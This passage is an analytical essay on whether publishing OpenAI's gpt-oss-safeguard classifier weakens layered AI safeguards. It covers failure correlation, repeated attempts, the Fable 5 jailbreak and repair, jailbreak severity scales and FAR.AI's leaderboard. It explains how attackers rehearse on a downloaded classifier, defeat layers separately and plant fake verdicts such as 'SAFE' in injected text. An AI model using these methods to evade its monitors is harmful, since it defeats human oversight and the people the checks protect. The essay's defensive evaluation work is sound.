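If an attacker practices on gpt-oss-safeguard and finds a wording of the toxin question that Safety Reasoner also passes, that alone does not get the attacker an answer. Astra may still refuse, the activation classifier may interrupt the text, and OpenAI may ban the account. Mavroudis's reply relies on these other safeguards. Their protection depends on how often they stop attempts that have already got past Safety Reasoner, which can differ a lot from how often they stop attempts in general.

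### The arithmetic of two layers

Let A mean that an attempt gets past the classifier a company is thinking of publishing, and B that it gets past everything else. The attacker needs both, so:

P(success) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If the layers fail for unrelated reasons, a miss by one doesn't change the chance that another will miss, and the developer can multiply the miss rates it measured for each layer to estimate how often all of them miss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this multiplication as the claim behind layering, and argues that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

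In a hypothetical example, 5% of attempts get past the classifier while it is private, and the other layers let through 10% of those, so 0.5% of attempts succeed. If publication lets an attacker get past the classifier every time but reveals nothing about the other layers, 10% succeed. That is twenty times as many, but the other layers still stop 90% of attempts. If those layers share the classifier's weaknesses, they might let through 60% instead.

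With shared blind spots, 3% of attempts would have succeeded before publication, so the rise to 60% is also twentyfold. That factor depends only on how good the classifier was while it was private. The other layers determine whether 10% or 60% of attempts succeed after publication.

OpenAI published only gpt-oss-safeguard, a model related to its private classifier, which should make the rise in successful attacks smaller. For example, an attacker who sends only wordings that gpt-oss-safeguard passes might get past the private classifier 30% of the time. If the other layers still passed 10% of those attempts, 3% of all attempts would succeed. But testing against gpt-oss-safeguard might also select wordings that the other layers tend to miss. If those layers passed 60% instead, 18% of all attempts would succeed.

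It takes surprisingly little correlation to spoil the multiplication. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that examine the same prompt:

P(both fail) = P(A) × P(B) + ρ × √[P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B))]

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures, and 0 means they are unrelated. With miss rates of 5% and 10%, a correlation of 0.3 raises the joint failure rate from 0.5% to about 2.5%. The second layer then lets through 49% of what gets past the first, although it lets through only 10% of attempts overall. It is still worth having because it halves the number of successful attempts. But a developer who multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of about five.

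### Which safeguards count as separate layers

Two classifiers in a cascade protect less well than two independent layers. Suppose a screening classifier misses 2% of dangerous messages and a more careful one misses 10%, for unrelated reasons. If both examined every message and either could block it, only 0.2% would get through. In a cascade, the second classifier examines only the messages that the first one flags, so the 2% that the first misses get through, along with 10% of the other 98%, for a total of 11.8%. The developer saves compute and avoids many false positives, but an attacker can succeed by fooling either classifier.

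A message that Safety Reasoner clears passes OpenAI's two-tier filter even if the topical classifier flagged it. For an attacker with a good copy of Safety Reasoner, A therefore covers the whole two-tier filter. B then contains Astra's own training to refuse, the activation classifier and the measures OpenAI takes against accounts. When the activation classifier raises an alarm, a separate check decides whether to block the answer. If a model similar to Safety Reasoner does that check, wording that gets past Safety Reasoner may get past the check as well.

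OpenAI has measured one part of B, finding that 2.7% of a fixed set of biology jailbreaks got past Astra's training. But OpenAI did not select those prompts for their ability to get past Safety Reasoner, so the 2.7% is closer to P(B) than to P(B given A). P(B given A) is the probability that matters if attackers can practice on a related classifier.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies this to the invented cases.

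| Case | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Private classifier, other layers fail separately | 0.5% | 5% |
| Relative published, other layers fail separately | 3% | 26% |
| Classifier itself published, other layers fail separately | 10% | 65% |
| Classifier itself published, other layers share its blind spots | 60% | over 99.9% |

In the third case, nine in ten attempts fail, but an attacker who can keep trying for an afternoon is likely to succeed. Account bans and monitoring matter so much to the argument because they limit n, the number of attempts an attacker can make.

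Bans also become less effective as the other layers weaken, because an attacker who succeeds more often loses fewer accounts before getting through. Suppose OpenAI bans an account after four failed attempts, and setting up a convincing new one takes five hours. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, an attacker loses about 49 accounts on average before the first success, and replacing them takes nearly 250 hours. If 10% succeed, the attacker loses about two accounts and ten hours.

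*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to include bans in a test. Testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them whenever it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to evade the identity checks on new accounts. The result estimates how many hours an attacker would need, which is easier to compare with how long real attackers would keep trying than a success rate is.

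Real attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, whereas independent attempts would have produced rates of 38% and 99%. More recent figures in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) show the same pattern. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on a single attempt and 20.0% within 15, compared with about 38% if the attempts were independent. This is probably because some targets are easy to breach in the first few attempts, while others resist almost every attack.

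These tests concern prompt injection, so the percentages are weak evidence about requests for weapons help. They do suggest that the formula overestimates what blind repetition achieves across many different targets. The formula can also underestimate the chances of a person who learns from each failure, because it doesn't account for the tenth attempt being more likely to succeed than the first.

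Attackers gain even more if they can tell which layer stopped them. If the layers have miss rates of 5% and 10%, an attacker who has to beat both at once needs 200 attempts on average. Working on each layer separately takes about 20 attempts for the first and 10 for the second, provided the two tricks still work when combined. *STACK* describes defeating a test pipeline in roughly this way, one stage after another. Publishing a classifier lets attackers work on that stage separately.

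### What tests of combined safeguards found

On the sample of prompts from Anthropic's first bounty, attack success fell from 14% with safety training to 2% with an input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. The same prompts succeeded only about 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards.

Sharma and colleagues suspect that the baseline is low because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. The other 84% of the prompts would have failed even without the safeguards. The safeguards reduced successes by a factor of about 30, and nearly all of that reduction came from the classifiers.

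In these figures, the input classifier let through about one in seven of the attacks that had beaten the safety training, and the output classifier let through one in four of those that remained. If an attacker could always beat the output classifier, the success rate on these prompts would rise fourfold, back to 2%, and the earlier layers would keep it from going higher. It is harder to say whether the two classifiers failed separately. Their failures were unrelated if the output classifier alone would also have let through one in four of the attacks that beat the safety training. But Anthropic added the layers in a fixed order, and the comparison has no result for the output classifier without the input classifier.

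In the 2026 study, Cunningham and colleagues measured correlation directly by ranking recorded jailbreak attempts by each classifier's suspicion scores and comparing the rankings. Rankings from the probe, which reads Claude's internal activations, matched those from a separate text classifier less closely than the rankings from two text classifiers matched each other. The researchers trained all of them on data from the same source, so the difference probably comes from what each one reads.

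The less correlated pair, the probe and the small text classifier, also let through fewer attacks than the two text classifiers combined, even though that pair takes more compute to run. The researchers set every system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so the difference does not come from refusing more of them. They chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used for the comparison, which makes all the results look slightly better than they should. Equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the small classifier, though.

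Similar evidence comes from programs that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A list of fixed text patterns combined with one judge missed only 1.3%, close to the product of their separate miss rates. Nobody was adapting attacks to these checks, and Yang does not claim to have shown that they fail independently. The pattern list also missed 53% of dangerous actions in an area it was not written for, so adding a different kind of layer does not help if that layer misses too much.

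Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment is less encouraging. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, using attacks that adapted to each safeguard. Without a safeguard, the main attack got harmful answers to 74% of requests. A guard model, a classifier much like Llama Guard, reduced this to 3%. With each of the other six safeguards, the rate was between 65% and 75%.

Multiplying those six rates gives 14%, but when the researchers attacked the six safeguards together, 57% of requests succeeded. One reason for the gap is that several of the safeguards blocked almost nothing the attack produced. Another is that some requests are easier to get answered than others regardless of the safeguards, so multiplying the rates counts the same difficulty six times. Difficulty explained about 71% of the correlation between these safeguards' failures.

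A more careful prediction was also too optimistic. The researchers counted the requests on which all six safeguards had failed when attacked one at a time, which came to 47%, ten points below the real result. This shows that a developer can't work out the strength of a system from separate tests of its parts. The experiment doesn't show that the safeguards share blind spots, because no pair's failures overlapped clearly more than those of two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model.

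Adding layers also increased refusals of harmless prompts. All seven safeguards together refused 83 of 100, while the worst single safeguard refused 39. Vicuna-7B is far weaker than Astra, and most of these safeguards are cruder than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, so none of the percentages apply to their systems. The result about testing parts separately probably does, because attackers target whatever system is in front of them.

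### Why recorded attacks are too easy

Much of the encouraging evidence comes from replaying old attacks, whose writers can't respond to the new system. Suppose a new classifier stops 990 of 1,000 recorded attacks. A developer may report a 1% attack success rate, but an attacker would take one of the ten that worked and build on it.

The same problem affects measurements of correlation. Even if two classifiers rarely miss the same recorded attack, an attacker can search specifically for prompts that fool both. Low correlation makes that search longer but doesn't guarantee that it fails.

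Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show how large the difference can be. One of their safeguards, a probe, blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts that the attack had adapted to it. The main attack, which surrounded each request with stock sentences, got past the guard model only 3% of the time. A second attack, which used a language model to rewrite the request itself until it sounded innocent, succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth as many tries.

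Anthropic's probe is a much more serious defense than the one in that experiment. Its training data included jailbreaks, and it reads every layer of the model instead of one. But the finding that it makes different errors from a text classifier comes from recorded attacks. When Anthropic published earlier results for classifiers that reuse a model's activations, it warned that best practice called for adaptive red-teaming before anyone took them "at face value". The final system was tested that way in its bounty. The result is reassuring about the whole system, but it doesn't show how often the probe and the text classifier failed together.

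The best evidence that OpenAI's layers can fail together is the series of universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards. Such a jailbreak works only if the model's refusals and the classifiers all fail on the same prompts. Experts with inside information could evidently make that happen repeatedly, at least in cybersecurity.

### What a red team changes

A red team blocks no requests itself, so it has no miss rate to multiply with those of the layers, but the repairs it prompts can lower their rates. It is most useful when it finds a weakness that several layers share. In Anthropic's older design, the shared weakness was that neither of the two classifiers saw the whole conversation, and Anthropic introduced the exchange classifier to fix this.

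OpenAI's figures from its repair of GPT-5.6 give a rough estimate of how often the other safeguards fail when the model does. The universal jailbreak found by OpenAI's automated search succeeded 83% of the time with blocking off and 10% with it on, so the remaining safeguards let through about 12% of the attacks that succeeded against the model alone. After the repair, they let through none. These figures cover one known attack, and the initial rate for a new one is unknown.

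In the invented example, removing a shared blind spot so that P(B given A) falls from 60% to 10% also lowers attackers' success rate after publication from 60% to 10%. Retraining the published classifier helps much less, because attackers can download the new version and practice until they beat it too. Retraining only the private classifier is more useful, because it closes the gap on the real service and makes the published model a slightly worse guide to what the private one will pass.

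A company that has published a classifier could extend the transfer test to its full system. Its red team would start from dangerous requests that the published model labels as safe, adapt them, and count how many get a useful answer. This would directly estimate how much the other layers protect once the published one has failed.

The estimate would need regular updating. In the safety case that Clymer and colleagues describe, testers continue their attacks after launch and watch social media and black markets for new methods, because more people look for weaknesses once a model is public. The developer uses the testers' results to keep updating its estimate of the risk, and strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before that estimate crosses a preset limit.

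## Whether weaknesses are repaired before attackers use them

When a red team finds a weakness, the developer has to repair it before an attacker finds it too. Developers rarely publish how long repairs take. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 and suspended three days later, after researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards.

### From launch to suspension

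Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered with fewer safeguards to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff by moving people from other teams. The resulting classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and switched flagged requests to a weaker model.

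At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. An outside partner sent the model harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, some disguised with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. UK AISI had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing but not completed one.

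Finding no universal jailbreak in a thousand hours is compatible with a true rate of up to about one per 330 hours of similar work. Once a model is public, 33 people working ten hours each would reach 330 hours. Anthropic didn't say how many narrower weaknesses the bounty had turned up.

After learning of Amazon's findings, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

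### A narrow bypass

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the bypass got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

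Anthropic considers the bypass minor because its classifier deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, such as asking a model to check a program for flaws. If the classifier blocked only requests for working attacks, a small mistake would let a dangerous one through. Anthropic calls the extra zone of blocked requests a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Someone who gets a blocked flaw check past the classifier has beaten the safeguard, but has obtained something that Anthropic blocked only as a precaution.

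A universal jailbreak would get the model to answer the whole class of requests, including those for working attacks. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found one for Fable 5. The bounty figure included only universal jailbreaks, so the bounty result and Amazon's report can both be accurate.

Anthropic made this assessment while it was trying to get its most capable public model back on sale. Its comparison covers the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and it published no results for the same technique on harder targets. The government evidently took the bypass more seriously at first. US CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary doesn't include the methods CAISI used or the number of attempts it made.

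### The repair and its costs

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. This figure covers only a known attack, as does the 0% that OpenAI reported after repairing GPT-5.6. Anthropic gave no figure for altered versions of the technique.

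The controls lasted 18 days, but that is only a rough guide to the repair time. Anthropic spent part of the period reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, so the classifier may have been ready earlier. It is also unclear when Anthropic first heard of the bypass. Attackers could have used the bypass on Fable 5 for up to three days after launch, until everyone lost access to the model on 12 June.

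The repair also affected harmless users, because the new classifier flags routine coding and debugging more often than the old one did. Anthropic didn't say how much more often. In the same month, the company replaced its hidden limits on AI research with visible ones, which it also expected to block more harmless requests.

Anthropic took longer to make its safeguards more precise. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. On 7 August, it announced a classifier that reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its own testing. Over several weeks, its staff had taken advice from experts, rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result or explain a symptom. The classifier still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so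 the person researching an antidote would get the weaker model.

Anthropic checked that the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish the share of such requests the classifier misses. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 85% reduction made the system easier to get past.

The change in cybersecurity came with Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives. Part of that reduction came from a change of policy rather than a more accurate classifier, because the company now lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Ordinary users could therefore ask for most of what Amazon's researchers had obtained three months earlier, which fits Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor.

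### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious the Amazon bypass was. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the company published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks within days of Fable 5's return. The scale has four criteria, and Anthropic worked on it with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

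| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or tasks it works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
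| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as "informational", the lowest level.

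Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

If Anthropic is right that eight other models could do the same work, the Amazon bypass would score at or near zero for capability gain. The scale might then give its lowest grade to a finding that led a government to restrict two models. That could mean the government overreacted, or that a company wrote a scale that reflects its own side of the dispute. Independent graders could help settle such cases. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the draft but object that developers still grade the jailbreaks of their own models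 and have a reason to play down the results.

Discoverability is the most relevant severity criterion for a published classifier. A technique that takes months to find by probing ChatGPT might take days to find by testing wordings on gpt-oss-safeguard, if the two systems share the weakness. Publication could therefore raise the severity of a jailbreak without changing what it does.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since released a similar framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the framework scores four comparable criteria from zero to three and gives capability gain the most weight in the final rating. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

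Both scales measure a jailbreak against what attackers can already do. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic, which adds little if the attacker can buy that service or use a model with weaker safeguards. This comparison makes sense for deciding which repair is most urgent, but it also means that a careless developer can lower the severity rating of every other company's jailbreaks by releasing a model that attackers can use instead.

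### Patching from a few examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of repairing a classifier quickly from a few examples, which they called rapid response. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appears, since no one had built a model that resists all jailbreaks.

Suppose that OpenAI's staff notice a user hiding the toxin question inside an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. One example is too little to train on, so OpenAI uses a language model to write many more puzzles of the same kind around other prohibited requests, and trains a classifier to block them. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the best version of this method, given one example of each jailbreak strategy, cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. An attack that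 had worked 30% of the time would then work less than 0.13% of the time, but altered versions might still work up to 2% of the time.

The importance of repairing a weakness quickly depends on how soon attackers could find it themselves. Suppose a red team has just discovered a weakness that attackers would take 30 days on average to find, with the same chance of finding it each day. If the repair takes 18 days, attackers have about a 45% chance of finding the weakness before it is fixed. Shortening the repair to two days lowers that chance to about 6%.

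If practice on a published classifier cuts attackers' average search to ten days, those chances rise to about 83% and 18%. These search times are invented, but the calculation shows why Mavroudis's answer depends on fast repairs as well as continual testing. A company that publishes a classifier related to its own and repairs weaknesses in two days could still be safer than one that publishes nothing and takes 18 days.

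A developer can't repair a weakness until it knows about the attack, and it gets no warning when attackers practice on a downloaded classifier. Even their first attempt on the real service may look harmless to every monitor. Stored conversations help because staff who learn of a new jailbreak can search them for earlier uses. For reasons like this, Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It has since let eligible Fable 5.1 customers choose to have no data retained while it prepares a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud.

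### Whether reports reach the developer

Amazon's findings got attention within days, but an independent researcher may have trouble getting any answer. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, the maker of Grok, in October 2025. His evidence included step-by-step guidance from the model on building a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply. The company, now called SpaceXAI, excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty program, as do Google DeepMind and Meta.

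Google says that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and directs people to the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. When they tried the buttons, they found no way to describe an attack method or to check whether anyone had acted on the report.

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement bars them from discussing even resolved weaknesses without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also find it unclear whether a participant may warn a second company that has the same weakness. This uncertainty could matter a lot for gpt-oss-safeguard, because wording that gets past it might also get past several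 companies' private classifiers.

After the suspension, Anthropic opened a more permissive program on HackerOne for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The program pays nothing and doesn't cover biology. Anthropic also planned a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to begin temporary measures immediately after confirming a jailbreak in the most severe class.

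Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center, an independent body, has accepted reports of software flaws, brought the affected companies together and agreed on a date for publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar organization for jailbreaks that would, among other tasks, publish how long each developer takes to repair them. Developers don't currently release such figures, so claims about fast repair rest on single cases like Fable 5.

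### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards. In July 2026 it measured how well four companies' models resisted attacks built from widely known techniques. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for these attacks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the published prompts instead of copying them because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of popular attacks but not the underlying methods.

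The building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They tried all 1,500 on each model in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

To save money, the testers first tried each attack on eight harmful requests per area. An attack that worked on at least half went on to 24 more requests, and one that worked on half of those went on to the full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 (75%) in any one area. The table combines the testers' counts with the totals and the highest cost estimate in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

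| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, as were nearly half of those on Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24 for cyberattacks alone. All these costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

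The true counts may be higher. When the researchers had people check 600 automatically graded answers, they found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. But nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, so some of the jailbreaks counted as successes may be less useful to an attacker than they appear.

FAR.AI says that defenses exist for every weakness it found and that other developers already use them. If so, the developers of Grok and Gemini could have fixed the weaknesses behind the hundreds of jailbreaks in their models but didn't. Repairs can also be uneven across subject areas. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

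### What a clean result leaves open

FAR.AI describes its leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean around 300,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. The $14,200 figure is likewise a lower limit for someone searching at random, and a specialist with a better method might spend less.

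UK AISI's universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 show that a model can pass FAR.AI's test and still be vulnerable. UK AISI's testers could adjust an attack after each failure, while FAR.AI sent each model a fixed series of prompts.

Attacks that adapt to the model's answers can succeed much more often than single prompts. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 models by the technology company Cisco. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a low single-digit percentage of single prompts succeeded, compared with nearly 25% of attacks that developed over a conversation. For Anthropic's models, the rate rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Three Amazon models, however, resisted conversational attacks better than single prompts. All of these models are older than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

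FAR.AI also has working relationships with the companies it ranks. It tests models before release for many developers, and *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* says FAR.AI's earlier red-teaming of GPT-5 helped bring about repairs. Timm and colleagues report that tests by their own group and others had found the latest Claude and GPT safeguards much stronger than earlier ones. Their earlier testing probably made them better testers, but it could also mean that Anthropic and OpenAI had already fixed weaknesses to the kinds of attack FAR.AI knows best.

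Other rankings show similar results. In August, the security company F5 Labs (2026) ranked Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last among the models it had just added. A later comparison by the security firm Gray Swan included newer models such as Fable 5.2. It found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

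FAR.AI got its clean result for GPT-5.6 Sol about nine months after OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard. Even simple attacks might have begun to work if publication had made OpenAI's defenses collapse, and they didn't. But FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks developed through repeated trial and error, including a method from *STACK*, a study in which researchers prepared an attack on a stand-in for the real safeguards. Those are the attacks that a downloadable classifier would make easier. The result is therefore consistent with a low risk from publication, but it doesn't measure that risk.

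## Companies that use the published classifier without the other layers

FAR.AI tested models from companies that can afford to look for weaknesses and repair them. A shop that downloads gpt-oss-safeguard to screen its customer service chatbot may have nobody to do this work, no second classifier, and no way to notice when one customer asks the same forbidden question in 50 ways. Mavroudis's answer relies on the safeguards behind the published classifier, and this shop may have hardly any.

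Suppose the shop wants to stop its chatbot from revealing how it decides on refunds, one of the uses that Nolan describes. Someone who wants to cheat the refund system can test wordings on a downloaded copy of the classifier. They don't have the shop's policy, but they can write half a dozen policies the shop might use and keep only the wordings that pass under all of them. The first one they send to the shop may then work, so even a strict limit on failed attempts wouldn't stop them.

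If the shop rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, that company's safeguards still cover requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, but they aren't designed to protect the shop's refund rules. If the shop runs an open-weight model, an attacker can download both the model and the classifier and rehearse attacks on the whole system. But anyone seeking dangerous knowledge from an open model can run it themselves without a classifier, so they don't need to trick the shop's chatbot. The shop's risks therefore mostly involve things specific to its business, such as customer records or teenage users.

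### False security and the alternatives

Nolan reports that some experts think the release may give companies a false sense of security, because public weights make it easier to write prompts that trick the classifier into ignoring its policy. She doesn't give an example of a company that has become less careful, but a clinic that had kept patient records away from its chatbot, for instance, might connect them after installing gpt-oss-safeguard. Even if the classifier stopped 95% of improper requests, the records would be less safe than before, when no request to the chatbot could reach them.

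Mavroudis and Trager reply that small companies couldn't train such a classifier themselves and that it will stop less determined attackers. This argument holds only if an adopter would otherwise have had less protection. For common kinds of harmful content, most adopters already had another choice. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model that accepts text and images and returns a flag and a score for each category of harm. OpenAI limits how many requests a developer can send and keeps the model on its own servers, so attackers can't practice on it unobserved. But developers can't add their own rules, such as a shop's refund rules, to the model's categories of harm.

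The alternatives were weaker for companies with their own rules. Zhang and colleagues tested several open classifiers that accept a written policy, giving them one rule at a time. The table shows how often each model identified exactly which rules were broken, with GPT-5.5 for comparison.

| Model | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions | Rules in invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
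| GPT-5.5 | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |
| FlexGuard | 26.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| DynaGuard | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| ShieldLM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The last three models are smaller, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so the comparison isn't at equal size. Working rule by rule is also expensive, since a policy with 29 rules takes 29 calls for every conversation. Still, before October 2025, a company that needed a downloadable classifier for its own policy would probably have had to use something worse.

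How much security a company gives up by choosing gpt-oss-safeguard also depends on what it would otherwise use. Replacing a private classifier gives up secrecy, but replacing Llama Guard or ShieldGemma does not, because attackers can download those too.

### The limits OpenAI states

*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI's technical report on the models, lists two limitations, both of which affect adopters. One is that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than these models. A new company rarely has that many examples, but a game forum whose moderators have removed posts for ten years may. The forum should at least compare a classifier trained on its own examples with the published one before choosing the published one for convenience.

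Running the model on all of a platform's content is also slow and costly, so OpenAI and ROOST advise adopters in the user guide to filter with cheaper classifiers first and save gpt-oss-safeguard for ambiguous cases. This has the same weakness as OpenAI's own two-tier system. If the forum first filters for words such as "cheat" and "aimbot", the advertisement for "a little helper" never reaches gpt-oss-safeguard, which might well have caught it.

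### How well the models resist prompt injection

OpenAI tested whether a user could override the models' instructions in a system message, the part of the input that the operator controls. In the prompt injection test, the system message contained an instruction not to output "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to get the model to output it anyway. In another test, the user tried to extract the system message itself. Each model's score is the share of attempts it resisted.

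| Model | Prompt injection | Extraction of the system message |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.780 | 0.832 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 0.728 | 0.993 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.639 | 0.881 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.512 | 0.867 |

Both safety classifiers resisted prompt injection less well than the general-purpose models OpenAI built them from. OpenAI says more research is needed to explain why the classifiers tend to do worse on such tests. The larger classifier was much better than its base model at keeping the system message secret, which helps adopters because their policy goes in that message.

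OpenAI cautions that these results describe the models in a chat setting, which it doesn't intend them for, so the score of 0.512 doesn't mean that half of all doctored advertisements would get through. But chat and classification inputs have the same structure, with the operator's rules in the system message and the attacker's text in the user message, so an adopter has good reason to run a similar test with its own policy.

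Research on other classifiers comes closer to the adopter's situation. In *WARD* (2026), a study of defenses for web-browsing AI agents, existing classifiers caught far fewer attacks when the malicious content included fake verdicts, such as "Benign", in the classifiers' own output format. They also failed more often when attackers had more tries to adapt to them, and anyone with a downloaded copy can try as many times as they want.

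An attacker who wants to fake a verdict needs to know its format, and many adopters will use a standard one. For example, Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail toolkit supports the model and instructs it to end its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", according to the documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*. An adopter can quickly change those words, which makes a copied attack less likely to work but won't stop a skilled attacker.

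### Guidance and tests since the release

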